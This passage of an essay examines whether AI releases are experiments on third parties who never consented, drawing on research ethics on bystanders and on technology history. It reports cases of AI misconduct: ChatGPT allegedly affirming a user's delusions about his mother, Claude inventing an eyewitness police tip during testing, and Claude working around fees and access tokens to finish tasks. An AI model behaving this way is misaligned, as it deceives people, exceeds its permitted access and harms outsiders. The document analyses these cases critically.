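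On 11 December 2025 Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its business partner Microsoft and Sam Altman in San Francisco. It was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). The estate's claims, which are unproven, are product defects, negligence and wrongful death. It alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions when it should have challenged them, and that it turned his paranoia towards his mother, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025).

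A murderer's use of ChatGPT is very weak evidence against it, because some of its hundreds of millions of users were bound to kill someone for unrelated reasons. The estate's case has to rest on what the chatbot told Soelberg. The estate claims that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and that it helped persuade him his mother was part of a plot. The second claim matters more for third parties because, if true, it links ChatGPT much more directly to her death. A man can have severe delusions for years without hurting anyone. If Soelberg was already ill, as the word "intensified" in the complaint suggests, ChatGPT might have made him worse without making him dangerous to his mother in particular.

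The best evidence would be Soelberg's full conversations with ChatGPT, in order, because they could show what he believed about his mother before he raised the subject and how those beliefs changed afterwards. The estate says it does not have them all. According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the full history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement. Even with the full record, nobody could be sure what Soelberg would have done without the chatbot. Testimony from the household will not settle it either, because both people who lived there are dead.

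The connection became public because Soelberg had posted about it and The Wall Street Journal wrote about the case later that August. OpenAI ran the service he was using, but a conversation log doesn't record what a user does after he stops typing. A search for misuse might not have identified him either. According to the estate, the danger was that ChatGPT agreed with him. Someone who sincerely believes in a plot against him is not trying to get around any rules. The same agreeableness had scored well that April in OpenAI's A/B test, which did not include people in Adams's position.

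### An agent acts on outsiders' systems

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was on the police department's site for unsolved murders.

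Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

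The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, as the police confirmed in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and published its findings on 9 October. The police, who had known nothing about the tip, called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

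The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data for which an organisation required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, said that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact", and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It attributed most of the cases to Claude working around an obstacle to finish a task when it should have stopped. But it said that in the case of the police tip, Claude seemed to be writing sample text for a form, without intending to mislead anyone.

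Here, unusually, there is little doubt that nobody would have sent the police this false tip without the model. People do send false tips, but in this case no user had a grudge or a delusion, and the model contacted the police without any human deciding to do so.

The harm was also tiny, and it came from a test, so the case is only indirect evidence about releases. But it shows how an ordinary instruction can leave a gap that a careful person would have filled with common sense. Customers leave such gaps too, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. A business using the same model on the open web could cause similar harm, and it would be less likely than Anthropic to review its logs two months later and publish what it found. Harm of this kind is easier to miss than the mistakes of self-driving cars, which have killed and injured people on the road.

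Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models also reached systems belonging to outside companies during tests in 2026. Exposure can therefore begin before release, and withholding a model does not entirely prevent it.

### Many small uses add up

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British agency that advises organisations on protecting their computers. In a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of its staff reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explained that the attackers were using software meant for authorised security testing and running it on cheap open models, which anybody can download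 and run on their own machines, or on access bought from illegal resellers.

The agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no ability he could not have had otherwise. It still called the tools an uplift in capability, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. An attacker who is no more skilled than before can therefore harm many more of the people who have left known weaknesses unfixed.

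The NCSC wrote that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years and can now be found in minutes. Without AI, some of the victims would probably have suffered the same attack later from a person, and others would have fixed the problem first or never attracted anyone's attention. AI probably accounts for a large part of the recent increase, but a much smaller part of the total.

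The agency added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation can follow that advice, but a hospital patient has no say in how the hospital protects its records. A patient whose records leak in such an attack neither used the AI system nor ran the computer that it helped to attack.

Figures from Japan give some idea of how many such people there may be. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists reports of leaks through unauthorised access by month of receipt. There were 166 in April, and the monthly number stayed below 200 through June, then rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September. The regulator received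 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year.

Leaks of personal data in Japan since April had affected about 260 million people, roughly twice the country's population. That total counts many people more than once, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) noted, and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the number of separate individuals is unknown. The organisations that reported possible leaks at the end of October included a life insurer, a discount shop, an airline, and Kyushu University and its hospital. People living in Japan would find it difficult to avoid all organisations of these kinds.

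It is much less certain how much of this is due to AI. The regulator's table does not mention AI. The link comes from *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, which says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people with AI tools but gives no count and does not name who thinks so. Part of the jump also has more ordinary explanations. A company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same leak, and one successful attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The October figures are preliminary, and in almost a quarter of the cases the number of people affected was still unknown.

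If reports had kept arriving at September's pace, there would have been about 160 in those 16 days. That leaves about 670 to explain. AI is a good candidate, since the timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain. But a few large attacks on shared suppliers might also explain many of the reports, and those attackers may or may not have used AI.

No developer could have learned about these intrusions the way xAI learned about the pictures. The maker of an open model receives no record of what people do with it once they have downloaded it. When an attacker buys access to a closed model from an illegal reseller, the developer may have a log, but the account in it belongs to somebody else. Information about the attacks comes from victims who reported them to government agencies, which can describe the attacks but cannot tell any particular company that its model was responsible. Reducing the number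 of users in a beta would not have helped much, because the attackers were using models that were already cheap and widely available.

### Why third-party harm goes uncounted

Before a developer can record an injury to a third party, the victim has to notice it, suspect that AI was involved, work out which system it was and find somewhere to complain. Someone at the company then has to match the complaint to a conversation, although the victim has no account and does not know whose account to look for. A dissatisfied user can skip most of these steps because the conversation is already on the screen, with a thumbs-down button beneath it.

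Grok's victims could at least tell which system to blame, because Grok had posted the pictures itself. A woman whose classmate alters her photograph in a private app may never see the result, and if she does, she probably can't tell which app he used. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for more than eleven weeks with no reason to think a machine had written it. Someone whose data leaks from a shop may get a letter about the breach, but the shop often won't know what the intruder was using. Linnet Taylor wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that experiments on this scale are frequently invisible to the people in them. This is especially true of people who have never used the product.

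Developers can miss harm to outsiders even when they have a complete record and are looking for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of the company's own tests for cases in which a model had got into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and with it an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material to share with an outside evaluator, METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The company could read everything the model had done in these tests, but in most cases of third-party harm, the important events happen where the developer cannot see them.

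Developers who deploy iteratively learn mostly about users, because ratings, return visits, support requests and account monitoring all start with someone using the product. Account monitoring does catch some people who are trying to harm others, such as the medical spammers OpenAI found, but it seldom shows whether anybody bought what they were selling or fell ill. Even a company that wants to fix the worst problems first will tend to fix its users' problems first, because those are the ones in its data.

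A small beta without incidents is also poor evidence that a wide release will be safe for people who do not use the system. If one user in 100,000 will use a new system to do serious harm to someone else, a beta with 10,000 users has a less than 10% chance of even one such case, while a release to 500 million users would lead to about 5,000. If the developer hears about one case in fifty, it will have a hundred complaints and may reasonably conclude that the problem is minor. The beta does protect third parties while it lasts, since it limits how many people can misuse the system.

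Harm can also be overcounted. People can blame AI for a murder or a data breach that would have happened anyway, and more newspapers will cover a striking story about a chatbot than an ordinary one. Benefits to third parties are also missing from the logs. A patient whose doctor catches a mistake with a chatbot's help has no reason to know about it, and so leaves no feedback. The undercounting of harm therefore doesn't show that releases do outsiders more harm than good.

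Nobody seems to have measured the size of the undercount. Breach reports would be one place to start, since companies in Japan already have to file them. The regulator's table has columns for the month and the number of people affected. The regulator could add one for whether the attacker used AI, though many companies would have to answer that they do not know.

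## Whose consent is needed

Step 3 of the critics' argument holds that experiments that put people at risk need those people's consent or, failing that, independent approval. Hardly anyone disputes that researchers need consent from the people they recruit, but bioethicists disagree about whether they also need it from bystanders the study puts at risk. Third parties to an AI release look more like these bystanders than like recruited subjects.

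### What users agree to

Every user has clicked "accept", but that counts as informed consent only if the user understood the risks and remains free to withdraw. American regulations, which Chwang quotes alongside several international codes, let a subject withdraw at any time "without penalty or loss of benefits".

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT that applied to a consumer in the European Union on 6 November 2025. Two people worked through a list of 59 questions for each service. None of the terms described in any detail what the service does or promised anything about its quality. All six companies promised 30 days' notice before changing the terms, but they could change the service itself without notice. Under terms like these, a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight,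 as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and its users will have agreed in advance without knowing what the change would be.

All six sets of terms also make the user solely responsible for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, although, as Pandit and colleagues point out, the user can neither inspect nor control the model. An ethics board would probably reject all six documents as consent forms, because the Common Rule forbids wording in which subjects appear to give up their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

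Users are also unlikely to understand what they have accepted. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, had to read 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI, to learn how six American developers use people's chats. All six appeared to train their models on customers' chats by default, and Meta's policies gave no clear way to opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats, although children cannot legally consent to that. Anthropic used to ask permission first, but announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless the user objected. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, found that large technology companies collected more data for AI training throughout 2025.

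A user who objects to being in an A/B test is free to leave, but will usually have to give up the product, whereas a patient who withdraws from a drug trial keeps her ordinary medical care. Opting out of training doesn't help, because it restricts only what the company does with the user's data, and the company can still change the model. The opt-out may not even cover all the data, since under the terms that Pandit and colleagues read, Anthropic would still train on a conversation if the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

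Terms of service are therefore a long way from informed consent, and they were not written to obtain it. They tell customers the rules and, as *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) observes, let the company protect itself if something goes wrong. That is enough for buying a kettle, because the buyer knows roughly what a kettle can do and consumer law covers the rest, but not for using a product that the company is varying to see how people react. Developers could fix this fairly easily. OpenAI's promised opt-in trials, for example, would come close to meeting the standards of research ethics if the invitations described the risks honestly.

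### Why the agreement stops at the user

Consent gives up a person's own claims, so nobody can use it to give up a third party's. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* applies this principle to research in which scientists grow small pieces of brain tissue from donated cells and cannot rule out that the tissue might become conscious. Donors can accept risks to themselves, but if the tissue is somebody, they cannot accept risks on its behalf.

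Terms of service mention third parties only to assign liability. All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined make the user liable for third parties' grievances, and when people used Grok to produce sexual images of children, X repeated that only users were responsible for the outputs. The person in the photograph has not agreed to this rule, though it might be fair between a company and its customer. A woman who uses Grok has accepted the same terms, but it would be absurd to read them as permission for strangers to undress her in images. The terms for Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, also prohibit customers from reporting a "serious incident" to the authorities unless AI law requires it, which would remove one of the few ways harm to outsiders comes to light.

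Users also put other people's words and pictures into their chats. A user who pastes in a friend's messages to ask what she meant shares the friend's data along with his own. Clinical researchers have long had the same difficulty. At a workshop that the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) summarised in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), Daniel Nelson, a former director of research protection at the Environmental Protection Agency, said that most clinical studies ask about family history. If researchers needed consent from everyone in the family tree, they might have to abandon the study.

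### Bystanders in research ethics

Suppose a university wants to test recycled wastewater in a student residence. The residents sign consent forms and agree not to drink from the taps. Then a visitor who has not signed a form fills a glass from one of the taps.

*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) includes a version of this case. In it, SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, considered how far review boards should take account of people like the visitor. It found that the federal rules barely mention them. Boards must have a procedure for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", and there are special provisions for fetuses and newborns, but the criteria for approving a study refer only to its subjects. Yet the government has accepted some responsibility for non-subjects in at least one case. From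 1975 it compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

SACHRP advised boards to identify risks to people outside a study and try to minimise them, but only where those risks exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. A board should ask how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. For example, the harm is direct if a volunteer passes an experimental infection to a relative, but the board need not have considered the risk that the relative would then react badly to an unusual treatment for it.

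An AI developer might welcome the last of these tests, since misuse harms its victim only through a user's decision. But the committee does not think that a human decision always breaks the causal link. It includes the sexual partners of people in HIV prevention trials, who sometimes take more chances because they overestimate how well the treatment protects them, and it suggests counselling the volunteers about this. Deliberate fraud weakens the causal link more than carelessness does, but a developer that releases a system partly to learn about fraud can hardly claim it did not foresee any.

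The committee's advice is about reviewing risks to bystanders and does not call for their consent. The committee accepts that telling bystanders may be impracticable, and that boards may decide low risks need no disclosure. The advice is not binding, and other authorities disagree with it in both directions. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, an informal survey of guidelines and scholarship, found some sources that give bystanders little or no consideration and others that protect them more than they protect trial subjects.

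### Using people and endangering them

In *Using, risking, and consent* (2020), the Rutgers University philosopher Alec Walen argues that researchers must normally get their subjects' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk, because research uses them as a means to whatever good the researchers hope to achieve. Bystanders may face a similar risk, but the research does not use them, so their consent is less often needed.

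To someone who falls ill, it may make little difference whether the researchers were using her. In *Transcending the Means Principle*, Walen explains why it might still matter by asking what each person's claim would stop others from doing. If the residence had no visitors, the university could run its test just as well, and with fewer moral concerns. A visitor with a right to forbid the test could therefore stop the university from doing something that would have been permissible had he not existed, and everyone who stood to gain from the test would be worse off because he was around. If the residence had no residents, there would be no test. A resident who refuses is therefore only declining to be of use, and takes away nothing that the university would have had without her. Walen concludes that claims like the visitor's must be substantially weaker than claims like the resident's.

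This is a good argument for not giving the visitor a veto, but it doesn't show that his safety matters less, and it leaves open how much risk he has to put up with. An expert panel faced that question in 2017, when the US National Institutes of Health asked it about a plan to infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects, to help develop a vaccine. Volunteers could agree to the risk, but their future sexual partners and any children those partners conceived could not. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who served on the panel, wrote in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that existing regulation dealt poorly with this problem. The panel wanted the risk to third parties to be close to zero. Nobody knew how long a volunteer could pass on the virus, so the study could not meet that standard, and the panel advised against it.

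The panel also thought the study's benefit was too small to justify the risk, partly because the sponsors did not plan to wait for the results. A later group, writing about similar trials for Covid-19, said explicitly that researchers had to minimise the risks to third parties, keep them reasonable in relation to the social value of the research, and keep them below an upper limit however valuable the research was.

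Holly Fernandez Lynch, a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist who had served on the Zika panel, came to think that its near-zero limit on risk to bystanders was too strict. She told the OHRP workshop that the limit protects bystanders better than some research subjects are protected. A board can waive subjects' consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of daily life and well above zero. She saw no reason to give bystanders more or less protection than that. She looked for research rules that allow higher risks without the person's own consent, such as those for emergency medicine, but found no good analogy.

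Outside research, though, people expose each other to more than minimal risk all the time. American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, generally makes them pay only if they have behaved unreasonably. A court asks how valuable the activity was, whether there was a safer way to do it, and whether the victim could have avoided the harm. Fernandez Lynch says that the choice between the two standards depends on whether risks from research are special. She tentatively leans towards holding both subjects and bystanders to the reasonableness standard.

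The reasonable standard suits AI better than a standard based on daily life, because AI changes daily life. Once everyone receives a few convincing fraudulent messages a week, a new system that adds a few more might count as posing no unusual risk. Careless early releases would then make it easier for later ones to pass. Some guidelines avoid this problem by counting only the risk that a study adds, according to *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*. The reasonable standard avoids it too, because it depends on whether the developer had a safer way to get the same benefit. When xAI gave Grok its image editor, the obvious safer option was to stop the editor from undressing people in photographs. The women in the photographs could have done very little to protect themselves, short of never appearing in a picture online.

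Seema Shah, a bioethicist and the lead author of the paper on the Zika panel, disagrees with Walen more directly. She told the same workshop that there is no good moral distinction between third parties and research participants who do not consent. Harm to third parties may even be worse when the risk is unfamiliar, because people can't take precautions without warning. Most people know to be wary of a badly spelled email from a bank, for example, but they may not suspect a phone call that imitates their daughter's voice.

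Walen and Shah partly answer different questions. Walen's argument is about who can say no, while Shah mainly worries about what happens to people nobody has asked. One can accept that bystanders have no veto and still insist that the risk to them have a low limit.

### Whether the evidence needs victims

Walen's argument helps AI developers only if they are not using third parties, and this is harder to judge than in the student residence case. Suppose a developer says it is releasing a system to get evidence about misuse, and every attempt to misuse the system against a third party fails. Would the developer still get that evidence?

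A developer would get much of its evidence even if nobody were harmed, because much of that evidence consists of attempts. When a user asks for a thousand messages from a fake bank and the system refuses, the developer learns what the user wanted, how he phrased it and, after enough such users, how common these requests are. OpenAI could have discovered its medical spammers even if no patient had bought the pills. By contrast, a professor of organisational behaviour whom Nelson described at the OHRP workshop wrote to 200 leading restaurants with a false story about a diner getting food poisoning, to see how management would respond. That study could not work unless the managers took the letter seriously, so it plainly used them.

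There are also reasons for the opposite answer. Filters block misuse that someone has anticipated. Iterative deployment is supposed to reveal misuse that nobody anticipated, which will usually get past the filters at first. A developer that saw only blocked attempts would be collecting evidence about problems it had already solved.

But getting past the filters does not in itself harm anyone. If a system writes a fake message from a bank, the user still has to send it and the recipient has to believe it. The developer can learn about the hole in its filters from the message alone, and normally hears nothing about what happens next. With Grok's pictures, the evidence of a hole was almost inseparable from the harm, because the chatbot posted them publicly as soon as it made them, and each new way around the limits also produced a new picture of somebody. Even in that case, xAI could have found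 many of the same holes by asking staff to attack the system with photographs of volunteers.

Evidence about consequences, by contrast, comes from people who have been affected. To test OpenAI's suspicion about short misleading posts, a developer would have to find people the posts had already misled. The same is true of learning which frauds cost people most, or whether a warning label works on those who see it. In principle, a laboratory study with volunteers could answer some of these questions, but developers themselves say laboratory results are a poor guide to real use.

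A critic could also say that the evidence depends on third parties even when every attempt fails, because fraudsters only attempt fraud when there is someone to defraud. Real misuse differs from a red team's exercise in having real targets. This is true, but it doesn't show that the developer uses those third parties, since the developer uses what the fraudster typed and it is the fraudster who uses the victim. Without third parties, the developer would have no evidence about fraud, but it would also have no use for any. It needs them to exist only in the way that someone studying burglary needs houses to exist.

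On balance, successful misuse is usually a side effect of a release. Most developers would give up the evidence it provides if they could prevent the misuse. Reviewing an incident afterwards doesn't mean the developer used the people it harmed, just as a coroner who learns from a death hasn't used the person who died.

It stops being a side effect when a developer arranges the release so that the harm will be informative. Suppose a company has a filter against fraud and isn't sure that it is worth the cost. It switches the filter off for a random half of its users and counts the complaints from people who receive their messages. Those people are now supplying the result, and on Walen's own argument they belong with the subjects. A company that has a safeguard ready and leaves it out for a month, to see how bad things get, is in much the same position. (If it leaves the safeguard out because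 it is in a hurry, it is being reckless, which is a separate complaint.)

Developers may come closest to using third parties when they appeal to the second of OpenAI's aims, giving society time to adapt. People adapt to fake photographs partly by seeing some, and partly by falling for one or hearing of somebody who did. The benefit here comes from exposing the public. The exposure may be mild and is supposed to be for the public's own good, but doctors don't usually accept that as a reason for skipping consent.

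### One objector in a million

Even where third parties have a claim to be asked, somebody would have to find them first, and nobody can say in advance which people a fraudster will write to. When a particular person is at risk, warning her may mean betraying somebody else, as Fernandez Lynch noted about participants whose partners don't know they are in a study. If Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT did show that his mother was in danger, OpenAI could have told her only by disclosing what he had written. That might have been right, but if a company routinely warned relatives, its users would soon confide in something else.

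The developer would also have to describe the risk, but it releases the system partly because it doesn't know what the risks are. Volunteers in the first trials of a new drug agree to unknown dangers, and their consent is valid because the researchers tell them the dangers are unknown. A developer could make the same disclosure, but it would be harder to tell eight billion people and give them a way to answer.

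The main difficulty is what to do if someone refuses. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, argues that if bystanders had the same right to consent as subjects, every one of them would have to agree, and any of them could stop the study at any time by withdrawing. Hardly any research would survive, since almost every clinical trial affects outsiders in some way, even if it only makes parking harder. The problem is worse for AI, because if one person in a million worldwide objected to a release, there would be about 8,000 vetoes.

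A critic might reply that if nobody can release an AI system without wronging someone, nobody should release one. Steel argues that the fault lies in the principle that everyone put at risk must consent. Drivers impose a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian they pass, and pedestrians have no right to forbid it. Such a right also couldn't belong to everyone, because it would sometimes be impossible to respect. Suppose that driving to work very slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home very slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both refuse consent, the driver has no permissible option.

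So the consent half of step 3 is false if it means that each person at risk has to agree. This weakens the critics' case less than one might expect, because Bengio never asked for individual consent, and Mizrahi's volunteers would be users. But the slogan that people are guinea pigs "without our consent" gets much of its force from the image of a single person whom nobody asked. When the slogan is applied to third parties, "consent" has to mean something more collective.

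### Who could agree for everyone

Telling people about a deployment is a modest substitute for asking for their consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* argues that informing people shows respect even when researchers have a waiver of consent, because people have their own perspectives and goals, and many want to know whether they are in a study. Before releasing a system that can imitate voices, a developer could announce it and explain how families might check who is calling. This would give third parties no say, but it would answer part of Shah's worry about people who can't take precautions.

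Martin and Schinzinger, whose textbook called engineering a social experiment, saw that engineers could not ask everyone individually. They thought consent could still be valid if the relevant information had spread widely in a form people could understand, and if a group agreed on behalf of many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. This might work for a factory, whose neighbours breathe the same air and can form an association. It might also work for some AI products, such as a new tool for screening tenants, where the company could ask tenants' unions for consent.

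Representatives are much harder to choose for general-purpose chatbots, because the people exposed to risk have little in common. The victim of a fraud, the colleague in an altered photograph and the patient whose hospital loses its records would need different representatives, and the developer might not know which of them to invite until after the harm. If the developer chooses the representatives, it will be tempted to choose agreeable ones. Steel uses a French trial of an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men to raise a further problem. Each participant had consented, but the trial might affect other gay men, for instance by breeding resistant bacteria, so perhaps gay men as a group should have had a say. But resistant bacteria do not stay within one group, so by the same reasoning everyone who has sex in France should have had a say too, and the argument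 sets no clear limit on who else to consult.

Medical researchers have had to write rules for a similar problem, because some trials assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to a treatment. A trial might treat the water in one village but not the next, and residents of the first could not sensibly opt out of the water. In 2016 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, recommended that researchers count as subjects both the people they collect data from and those merely exposed to the intervention. This gives third parties more protection than is usual. If a developer gave an image editor to one city and withheld it from another to compare the number of complaints to schools, it would be running this kind of trial, and under the committee's recommendation the subjects would include pupils who had never used the editor.

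If they count as subjects, researchers have the usual duty to get their consent. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* traces this duty to Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves, so one must respect their choices and never treat them as mere means. Under the Ottawa Statement of 2012, a set of international guidelines for cluster randomized trials, a gatekeeper such as a village chief or headteacher may admit the village or school to a trial but may not consent on behalf of its members. Where individual consent is impossible, an ethics board has to waive it. Every guideline that *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* compares allows this only if the risk is no more than minimal, a condition the editor would probably not meet.

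These rules therefore offer much less collective consent than one might hope, because they replace consent with a board's judgement and a limit on risk. They also apply only to developers that compare one place with another. If a company gave the same editor to every city at once, it would expose far more pupils, but the rules would not apply because there would be no trial and no subjects.

Steel thinks that a democracy needs no special body to consent to research. A community is entitled to decide through elections, laws and officials what research may happen in it, just as it decides how people may drive and how strong their floors must be. On this view, researchers who obey the law already have the community's permission, even if nobody has held a public meeting. Meetings and advisory boards can improve a study and the quality of the permission, but the permission doesn't depend on them.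 American regulators take a similar position on emergency research without consent, where investigators must consult the community but need not do what it says.

This is a serious challenge to the critics, because it implies that any lawful AI release in a democracy already has the only kind of consent that third parties could give. Steel grants that democracies are imperfect and neglect some of their citizens, but points out that they also set taxes and food standards for those citizens. Anyone who thinks that every such failure cancels a government's authority over research should think the same about its authority over everything else.

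The argument has limits, though, and several of them apply to AI. Permission granted by law covers only what is lawful, and several governments suspected that Grok's pictures were unlawful.

Timing also matters. Legislatures wrote rules specifically for medical research after decades of scandal and debate. Steel holds that where a legitimate state has made no special rule, complying with the general law is enough permission. That seems right when a parliament has debated chatbots and decided to leave them alone, but it is much less convincing when a feature reaches millions of people before any parliament has heard of it. The European Union eventually banned "nudification" apps, but the ban began to apply eleven months after Grok started producing undressed images of people. It is hard to read the absence of a ban during those months as Europe's consent.

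Anyone who wants the public to have a real say over AI also has to accept that it will sometimes say no for bad reasons. In the early 2000s, researchers planned trials in Cambodia and Cameroon of a drug that might prevent HIV infection. As Steel recounts, activists raised some fair questions, such as what care participants would get if they became infected. But rumours also spread that the drug itself contained HIV, and both governments cancelled the trials.

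A government can speak only for its own people, but a chatbot released in California may soon have users, and victims, in countries whose governments represent hardly anyone. Steel compares a community under such a government to an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors don't wait for consent before stopping the bleeding, but they should be slower to act when the choice depends on the patient's values and can wait. His example of research that may go ahead is a study in Burkina Faso of roof coatings that keep houses cool, since it is hard to imagine a majority anywhere preferring hotter houses. A translation tool might pass the same test. It is much harder to guess how people would vote, if they could, on a system that can copy a stranger's face or voice, and Steel counts that kind of doubt strongly against proceeding.

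## The reply that every new technology is introduced this way

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that AI is arriving the way other technologies did, since nobody held a referendum before the first cars, smartphones or websites. Three arguments could support this reply. The first is that society has always let new technologies spread without asking anyone. The second is that, to be consistent, anyone who objects to AI releases would also have to condemn nearly every other innovation. The third is that nobody can predict what a new technology will do, so the best way to learn is to introduce it gradually and watch. The first is the weakest and the third is the strongest, but anyone who relies on the third accepts that a release is an experiment.

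### The appeal to history

The iPhone fits this argument well. Apple announced it in January 2007, and within about ten years smartphones were nearly everywhere, bringing large benefits along with some serious harm to privacy and attention. Apple needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission, but only for the phone's radio, not for its possible effects on society. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) asks why people accepted this when they would have insisted on a decade of trials for a new cancer drug.

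Cars are an even better precedent, because they harmed people who never drove. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, people who had never owned a car had already been breathing it for years.

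But the smog is hardly an argument for doing the same again, and neither is the lead that oil companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s. In the following decade Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, use this episode to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. Anyone who lived near a busy road was exposed to the lead without being asked, and it is worse that this went on for decades.

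New technologies have also not always been introduced this way. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that it had tested for flavour but not for toxicity, and the drug killed more than a hundred people. The following year Congress required drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. A manufacturer in 1936 could have truthfully said that medicines had always been sold without such proof. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

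A better historical argument is that permissiveness has benefited the public. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, note that a boy born in Massachusetts in 1850 could expect to live to about 38, and that the American death rate from accidents has halved since 1900. They credit wealth and technology with much of the improvement. But governments were also adding safety rules for much of that time, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from leaving inventors alone. And even if the public gained on average, the people who breathed lead could still complain about how they were treated.

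### The appeal to consistency

The appeal to consistency succeeds if the critics' principle is that everyone put at risk must agree. Under that principle, one nervous neighbour could have stopped the electrification of a city. Van de Poel raises this objection to Martin and Schinzinger's proposal to govern engineering by informed consent. Step 3 of the critics' argument fails for the same reason when it demands individual consent.

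Critics could instead ask for independent approval only when a technology is experimental in van de Poel's sense, which would exempt familiar products and most software updates. The requirement would have applied to the smartphone in 2007 and ChatGPT in 2022, and probably to social media before either.

Many critics would readily accept that list. Mizrahi noted in The Hill that dozens of American states were suing technology companies, including Meta, over the harm their platforms had alledgedly done to young people's mental health. A critic who thinks governments were too relaxed about social media can agree that his argument applies to it too.

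The harder problem is where to draw the line. Van de Poel admits that how much experience people need depends on the technology and on which effects worry them. Almost every new app does something that no earlier app did, and an agency that reviewed them all would have little time for the dangerous ones. Philosophical Disquisitions doubts that anyone will ever demand this sort of scrutiny for the latest social network. This is a reason to set a high threshold, perhaps based on how many people a product will reach and how badly it could hurt them, but it doesn't support the claim that no threshold is possible.

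Consistency also causes trouble for the defender. If AI should be treated like other technologies, somebody has to decide which ones.

### Drugs and aircraft

Mizrahi and Bengio's examples are drugs and aircraft. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it, and a new type of airliner may not carry passengers until an aviation authority has certified the design. So not every new technology is introduced the way chatbots are, and defenders of iterative deployment have to explain why AI should be treated like phones rather than drugs.

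The best explanation is that trials suit drugs better. A drug acts on the body in much the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so a trial with a few thousand volunteers can reveal its common side effects. According to van de Poel, doctors usually know at least what kinds of harm are possible, even when they can't reliably estimate their probabilities. But much of the harm from a chatbot depends on what its users decide to do. A trial on informed volunteers, as Mizrahi proposes, would include few fraudsters, and those few would probably not attempt fraud while being watched.

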